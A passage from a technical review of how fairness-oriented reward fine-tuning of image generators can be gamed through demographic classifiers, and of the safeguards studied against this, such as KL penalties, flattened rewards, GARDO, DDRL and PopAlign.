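People can confirm that half the faces are women's without noticing that the women all have the same hair. Counting individual cues before and after training can reveal this, but only if the samples are large enough. In the earlier example, the number of long-haired women went from 16 of 20 to 48 of 50, a difference that could still be due to chance. With the same shares among 200 women from each model, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

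Automatic cue detectors also make errors, so their counts need the same caution as gender labels. Teo and colleagues report that one network, classifying CelebA faces for heavy makeup, misclassified 7.5% of the faces in one class and 11.7% in the other. These error rates may also drift during training, though less directly, because the generator receives no reward for misleading the makeup detector.

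Another way to measure variety is to average the similarity between faces of the same group, as AlDahoul and colleagues did for race. The network that converts the faces into vectors determines which differences count. Teo and colleagues tested a similarity-based method for estimating group proportions, using a network trained to recognise everyday objects. It worked well for gender but made large errors for black hair. The estimates improved considerably after they fine-tuned the network on faces labelled for hair colour. The original network evidently captured too little information about hair colour, and a measure of variety based on it could fail to detect that a set of faces all had the same hairstyle.

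The network used to judge the images should also differ from the one that supplied the reward. CLIP's vectors would be a poor choice for judging MultiMaxPO, because training has already moved the images in CLIP's space. Onoda and colleagues count the racial categories that appear for each prompt but don't measure variety among people within a category.

### Changing one cue at a time

Counts show that a cue has become more common, but not whether it earned the reward. Suppose that more of the generated women wear lipstick after training. Editing the pictures can help decide whether the classifier rewarded the lipstick or the generator simply associates it with women. Balakrishnan and colleagues used matched faces in this way to test classifiers, and the same design would work on a fine-tuned generator's output:

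1. Collect the faces whose label switched from "male" to "female" after training.
2. Remove one cue, such as the lipstick, and leave everything else as it is.
3. Run the training classifier and a second classifier on the original and edited versions.
4. Ask people, separately, which gender they see in each version.

The effect of the cue on the training classifier is the average drop in its "female" probability,

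E = average of p(x) − p(x without the cue)

If E is close to zero, the lipstick did not help the generator much and probably spread as a side effect. If removing it returns many faces to "male", the lipstick misled the classifier on the faces that people saw as men both with and without it. On the faces that people saw as women both times, the "female" label was right but relied on a stereotyped cue, and the reward would have undercounted women without lipstick.

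An edit can change more than the intended cue. In the matched faces, for example, lengthening the hair also added a beard. People therefore have to check that only the intended cue changed. A control edit also helps, such as passing the picture through the same editing software without making any visible change. If the label still changes, the classifier was probably responding to a fine texture that the software removed rather than to the lipstick.

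Shen et al., Chen et al. and Onoda et al. don't report an experiment of this kind on their fine-tuned models, so their evaluations don't show how much of the measured balance would remain if the women had shorter hair or the Black people had lighter skin.

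## Safeguards and how well they hold

Most safeguards against reward hacking in image generation come from work on other rewards, such as scores for human preference or correctly spelled text. The main exceptions are parts of the fairness methods. Shen and colleagues trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net, compared faces with real photographs and set a separate age target for each group. Chen and colleagues added generated faces to their classifier's training data. For most other safeguards, we have to infer from their mechanisms how they would work with a demographic reward.

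| Safeguard | Reward in the main tests | What it is most likely to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the worst nearby image | Human preference | Misled classifier |
| KL penalty on every image | Text rendering, object composition, human preference | Large collateral changes |
| KL penalty on suspicious images only | Text rendering, object composition | Misled classifier |
| Training on data alongside the reward | Video quality | Misled classifier, collateral changes |
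| Several rewards at once | Object composition, human preference | Visible flaws, some collateral changes |
| Learning from preferred sets of images | Gender and race | Misled classifier |

The last column is an inference. None of these safeguards directly targets stereotyped cues.

### Judges that are harder to fool

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack. Fine-tuning through a reward's gradient can find the same kind of tiny, misleading change to an image that such an attack uses.

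The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on images altered to maximize its error. This improved the images produced with classifier guidance, but Kim and Sim consider it impractical for models of human preference because it needs a more powerful network and more labeled data. It may be easier for demographic classifiers, since FairFace alone has more than 100,000 labeled faces.

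Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged. It replaces an image's score r(x) with the lowest score in the image's immediate neighbourhood, which they call the flattened reward:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

Here δ is a change to the image and ρ is its maximum size. The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The method also makes a small worst-case change to the generator's weights, then updates the original weights to raise the score that remains after both changes.

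Suppose that a gender classifier gives two faces a "female" probability of 0.97, and that the worst small change lowers the first to 0.95 and the second to 0.30. With the ordinary loss, −log p, both faces score 0.03. With the flattened version, the first scores 0.05 and the second 1.20, so training can no longer treat the second face as a success. (These numbers are invented.)

Kim and Sim fine-tuned several generators with HPS, a model of human preference, as the reward. They used two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward, as a check. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the largest improvement came with AlignProp, an existing method that follows the reward's gradient:

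| Method | HPS (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, which suggests mild reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores rose. The benefit was much smaller for methods that already worked well, such as ReFL, whose PickScore rose only from 21.96 to 22.13. Participants in a 17-person study also tended to prefer the new images, though Kim and Sim say the study was too small for definitive conclusions.

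During one training run, they also tracked how sharply the reward dropped when the image changed slightly. Sharper drops went with lower PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the sharpness of the drop and image quality could both change as training goes on without one causing the other.

For a demographic reward, the method should help when the classifier is misled, particularly by a fine skin texture that a tiny change can disrupt. It should do little against stereotyped cues, because a tiny change doesn't shorten a woman's hair or remove her lipstick. It might even encourage them. A face near the classifier's decision boundary can lose its label after a small change, while a face with long hair and heavy makeup may keep it, so the flattened reward would be higher for the more stereotyped face. Nobody seems to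 have tested this.

Developers could also combine several classifiers in an ensemble and use the lowest probability any of them gives. If one classifier gives a man's face a "female" probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.20, the reward uses 0.20, so exploiting a quirk of the first classifier no longer produces a high reward. But this fails when the classifiers share a weakness, as InsightFace and DeepFace do with "unhappy" women. Developers also need a separate classifier to check the result, because those in the ensemble are no longer independent evaluators.

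Using a reward model that writes an assessment before giving a score may also help. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that such models resist hacking better than models that give only a score, a finding from RewardDance, a project on general visual quality. A vision-language model that describes a face before labeling its gender would be a similar design, but its description could still rely on stereotypes.

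### Limits on drift

Liang, Zhang and Yang found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) that KL penalties like the one in Fair-GRPO delay reward hacking but don't prevent it. The penalty slowed training, but pictures from runs with and without it had similar faults once the runs reached similar rewards. With human-preference rewards, the pictures converged on a few styles and colours. With GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and positions, backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. The comparison was qualitative, so we can't tell exactly how similar the faults were.

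Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, explain why the penalty can fail. At each step, it compares the original and fine-tuned models' predictions for a noisy image produced by the fine-tuned model. As training continues, these images become unlike those in the original model's training data, and the original's predictions for them become unreliable. The two predictions can then stay close even as the picture gets worse. In one run with a strong penalty, the KL divergence levelled off, but a noisy texture still appeared in the videos. Such a texture would be a particular concern with a demographic reward, given the damaged skin in Shen and colleagues' U-Net experiment.

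*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also criticizes most reward fine-tuning for constraining the sampling process and not the distribution of finished images. Fairness depends on that distribution, since developers want to change the proportions of the groups without reducing the variety of people within each one.

Some unwanted textures may come from excess noise that reinforcement learning adds during sampling, which leaves artifacts that a reward model may score as detail. Liu and colleagues' survey describes Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, which removes the excess noise but keeps the randomness. With a demographic reward, this could leave fewer accidental textures for training to reinforce.

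He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images. They look for images that do much better on the training reward than on two other scores, one for aesthetics and one from ImageReward:

U(x) = w(x) − (w₁(x) + w₂(x))/2

Here w(x) is the share of the other images in the batch that image x beats on the training reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding shares for the other two scores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores has a U of 0.70, which makes its reward suspicious. The method penalizes only the images with the highest U. It also periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent version of the fine-tuned model, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back.

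The main tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows the results after 600 steps of training to render text correctly. HPSv3 is a human-preference model that was not used in the training, and diversity measures how much the images in a group differ.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
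| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO reached the same text accuracy as training without a penalty, while its HPSv3 score stayed close to the original model's. A well-targeted penalty can therefore do more than slow training. But after 1,400 steps, GARDO's text accuracy was 0.96 and its HPSv3 score had fallen to 9.51, so some of the benefit may come from delaying the decline. With GenEval as the reward, GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.91 without a penalty, but this was also below the original model's score.

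He et al. did not test a demographic reward, and the scores they used for comparison wouldn't suit one. An attractive picture of a man whom the classifier labels female could score well on both aesthetics and ImageReward, in which case the method wouldn't penalize it. Other demographic classifiers would be a better comparison for gender, but their ordinary disagreements about race could cause problems. The MultiMaxPO evaluators disagreed about most of the images that FairFace labeled Indian or Latino. A penalty triggered by disagreement could pull many such images back towards what the original model produces, which may include few Indian or Latino people.

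Ye and colleagues replace the KL penalty with ordinary diffusion training on a fixed set of examples. In simplified form, the loss of their method, DDRL, is

L = ‖ε(x̃ₜ, t) − noise‖² − A · log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The first term measures how well the network estimates the noise added to a dataset example to produce x̃ₜ. The second makes a generated sample's denoising steps more likely when the sample's advantage A is positive. The dataset can contain real data or samples that the original model generated before fine-tuning. Because these examples don't come from the fine-tuned model, the first term stays reliable even if that model's output goes wrong.

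The main tests were on video generation, and viewers compared videos without knowing which method had made them. In an early comparison with the original model, they preferred DDRL's videos in 32% of cases and the original's in 16%, with the rest tied. Three training runs with other methods won only 4% to 8% of their comparisons with the original and lost 32% to 84%. One of those methods, DanceGRPO, later reached a higher reward than DDRL on a text-to-video test (0.715 against 0.604), but viewers who compared the two directly preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points.

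The closest test of this safeguard in a demographic setting comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used a similar denoising loss alongside their skin-tone reward. The human-preference score still fell sharply, so adding such a loss doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve image quality.

### Why these limits can preserve stereotypes

A limit on drift treats the original model as a safe place to stay, including the stereotypes in its pictures. This follows from the distribution that training with a KL penalty would ideally reach:

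p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the original model's probability for image x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two images have the same reward, their relative probability stays exactly as it was in the original model.

Suppose 80% of the women in the original model's pictures have long hair. If every picture of a woman earns the same reward, that share stays at 80% however many women the fine-tuned model depicts.

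A classifier that favors long hair makes this worse. If long hair adds 0.5 to the reward, the ratio becomes 4 · exp(0.5/β):

| Penalty strength β | Women with long hair |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

A stronger penalty therefore limits how much the reward can amplify the stereotype, but even the strongest cannot bring the share below 80%. (The numbers are invented, and real training only approximates this ideal.)

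A strong penalty can also preserve some of the original gender imbalance. If 20% of the original model's pictures show women and the rest show men, the reward must quadruple the ratio of women to men to reach an even split. But a reward such as Fair-GRPO's shrinks as the groups become balanced, so the penalty can stop the generator before it reaches that point.

A strong KL penalty can make it hard for a model to learn to produce images of things it almost never depicted before fine-tuning. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten. The original model drew the right number only 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 9% after training with a strong KL penalty, compared with 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. A strong penalty might also make it hard to train a model to depict people from a rarely depicted group, or women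 with an unusual hairstyle.

Updating the reference model, as GARDO does, makes it easier for the image generator to move away from its original stereotypes, but also lets new ones build up. If the share of women with long hair rises from 80% to 84% before an update, the penalty then measures change from 84%.

With DDRL, the dataset takes the place of p₀ in the formula, so developers can choose what the generator stays close to. A dataset with many kinds of women and men could counteract stereotypes, much as AlDahoul and colleagues made faces less alike by fine-tuning on varied photographs. But if 80% of the doctors in the dataset are men, it will pull the generator away from a 50% target. Examples from the original generator will bring back both its skew and its stereotypes.

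### Several rewards at once

Developers can also train on several rewards together, so that an image has to score well on all of them. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval alone, it often drew the right objects but left out the background. Adding HPS, the human-preference reward, produced fuller scenes and more natural compositions. But this only delayed the hacking and made it less severe. The generator could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

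Adding rewards also slowed progress on the original reward. Liang et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations. Their method scored 0.976 on GenEval when that was the only reward and 0.924 when they added HPS and CLIP. With the same change, GRPO's score fell from 0.962 to 0.771. He et al. saw a similar slowdown when they gave text rendering 80% of the weight and split the rest between aesthetics and ImageReward.

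Neither team included a demographic reward. In a fairness experiment, a quality reward could discourage damaged skin or a missing background, but it could also add its own bias, such as PickScore's tendency to favor youth and lipstick. Liu and colleagues note that reward models also tend to favor particular styles, compositions and colors.

The other reward terms could have the most influence once the groups are balanced. In a group of images showing ten women and ten men, Fair-GRPO's gender reward is zero for every image, so only the other terms can make the total reward differ. Standard GRPO then divides these differences by their standard deviation, however small it is. If half the images have a quality score of 0.52 and the other half 0.50, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If images with lipstick score slightly higher, that small difference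 could become a strong training signal.

He et al. identified this amplification as a cause of over-optimisation. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation in the text-rendering experiment, the HPSv3 score rose slightly, from 8.11 to 8.32, but stayed well below the original model's 9.70. Liu et al. describe another approach, D²-Align, which finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to its stylistic preferences and removes it. D²-Align would help here only if it identified youth and makeup among those preferences.

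Hong and colleagues propose rewarding the absence of defects to address the duplicated limbs and distorted objects in their experiments. This might introduce less bias than rewarding general appeal. It should penalize some of the image damage that can occur when the classifier is misled, but not a clean picture of a man whom the classifier labels female.

Of the additional rewards, one for variety is the most relevant to stereotypes. When an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the image's distance from the most similar image in the group, measured with the DINOv3 network. In the GenEval experiment, this raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95. Applied to a fairness reward, this method would give less credit to an image of a woman who looks like another woman in the group. But images of two women with the same hair and makeup could still earn full credit if their backgrounds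 differed.

Comparing faces directly avoids the problem with backgrounds. DisCo, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, penalizes similar faces within a picture of several people. It raised a measure of distinct faces from below 50% to 98.6%. But a network that compares facial features may ignore hairstyles. The method was also designed to stop a generator from repeating the same face, not to balance demographic groups.

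### Taking the classifier out of the training loop

A generator can't exploit a classifier's mistakes through repeated feedback if it never receives the classifier's scores. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, train SDXL on a fixed collection of images, and they tested their method on gender and race. It adapts direct preference optimization, which usually learns from pairs in which people prefer one image to another. Because fairness depends on proportions, PopAlign compares whole sets instead:

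1. ChatGPT writes 300 prompts about people without mentioning gender or race.
2. SDXL generates 100 images for each prompt. These form the set to move away from.
3. The researchers add words for gender and race, as in "Asian male engineer", and generate ten images for each new prompt. These form the preferred set.
4. A face detector and a classifier check whether the images show the requested people, and the researchers drop sets that are wrong or ambiguous.

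They add the demographic words because SDXL rarely produces a balanced set without them. Li and colleagues found six women among 100 images for "doctor" and none among 100 for "engineer".

Training on whole sets would take too much computation, so they derive a loss that handles one image at a time. In simplified form, it is

−log σ(±β · (log(p(x)/p₀(x)) − μ))

where σ converts a number into a value between 0 and 1. The sign is plus for an image from the preferred set and minus for one from the other set. The fraction p/p₀ compares the image's probability under the fine-tuned and original models, and μ is the average of its logarithm over the batch. Training therefore makes images from the preferred set more likely than they were in the original model, relative to the average, and images from the other set less likely.

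PopAlign reduced the discrepancy score by 0.233 for gender and 0.408 for race, and Li and colleagues report comparable image quality. They also used human raters. But the discrepancy score requires a demographic label for every image. If the same classifier filtered the training images and supplied those labels, the score would favor faces that the classifier recognizes easily.

The classifier selects images before training, so the generator can't learn new ways to fool it, but the filter can still reduce variety. If a classifier with Watson's error rates for dark-skinned women filtered a set of images with equal numbers of long-haired and short-haired women, 55% of the remaining women would have long hair. The filter applies that difference once, whereas a reward from the same classifier could reinforce it at every update. Dropping ambiguous images may also remove androgynous people.

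The preferred images may be stereotyped because SDXL makes them from prompts with explicit demographic words. If SDXL gives women more makeup when prompted with "female doctor" than with "doctor", training will favor women with more makeup. It will also push against the six women in the other set, since the loss treats every image in that set the same way. The loss is not designed to separate the demographic difference from other differences, such as clothing or background, so training may change those too.

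A simpler method is to fine-tune the generator on only the varied synthetic images, using the ordinary diffusion loss. This leaves no reward to hack, but the generator may lose the ability to produce subjects missing from those images. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of three bell curves. The outer two represent men and women, and start with 67% and 9% of the probability. The middle one represents unrelated subjects, such as trees or buildings. The training data covered only the outer curves. PopAlign and ordinary fine-tuning both balanced those two, but ordinary fine-tuning also lost the middle curve. A large image generator is far more complex than this model, and developers could add pictures of other subjects to the training data to guard against such losses.

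Chen and colleagues' experiment is a more realistic test of fine-tuning on a varied collection, although most of their images were photographs. This ordinary fine-tuning improved their fairness index less than Fair-GRPO did, but part of Fair-GRPO's advantage could come from exploiting SpaFreq's errors, which the model had no opportunity to learn through ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and write the target into the prompts. For 100 pictures of doctors with a target of half women, they could add "female" to 50 prompts and "male" to the rest. They then control the requested proportions directly, and there is no reward to exploit. But the images reflect the generator's stereotypes about the added words, such as the narrow range of faces that Stable Diffusion produced for "Asian".

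Changing the prompts works only while the developers control them, because users of a downloadable model can leave out the added words. Li and colleagues prefer to correct the model before its release, because methods that add instructions during generation may need a list of known biases. Like prompt changes, Park and colleagues' Entanglement-Free Attention avoids using a classifier, but it relies on a trained addition to the generator.

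All these methods still need someone or something to label the results. Park and colleagues used CLIP to measure gender and race balance, and developers who add demographic words to prompts have to check whether the generated images match them. If a classifier does the labeling, its mistakes can distort the estimated balance, but they don't become a training signal unless developers use the scores to choose between models or settings.
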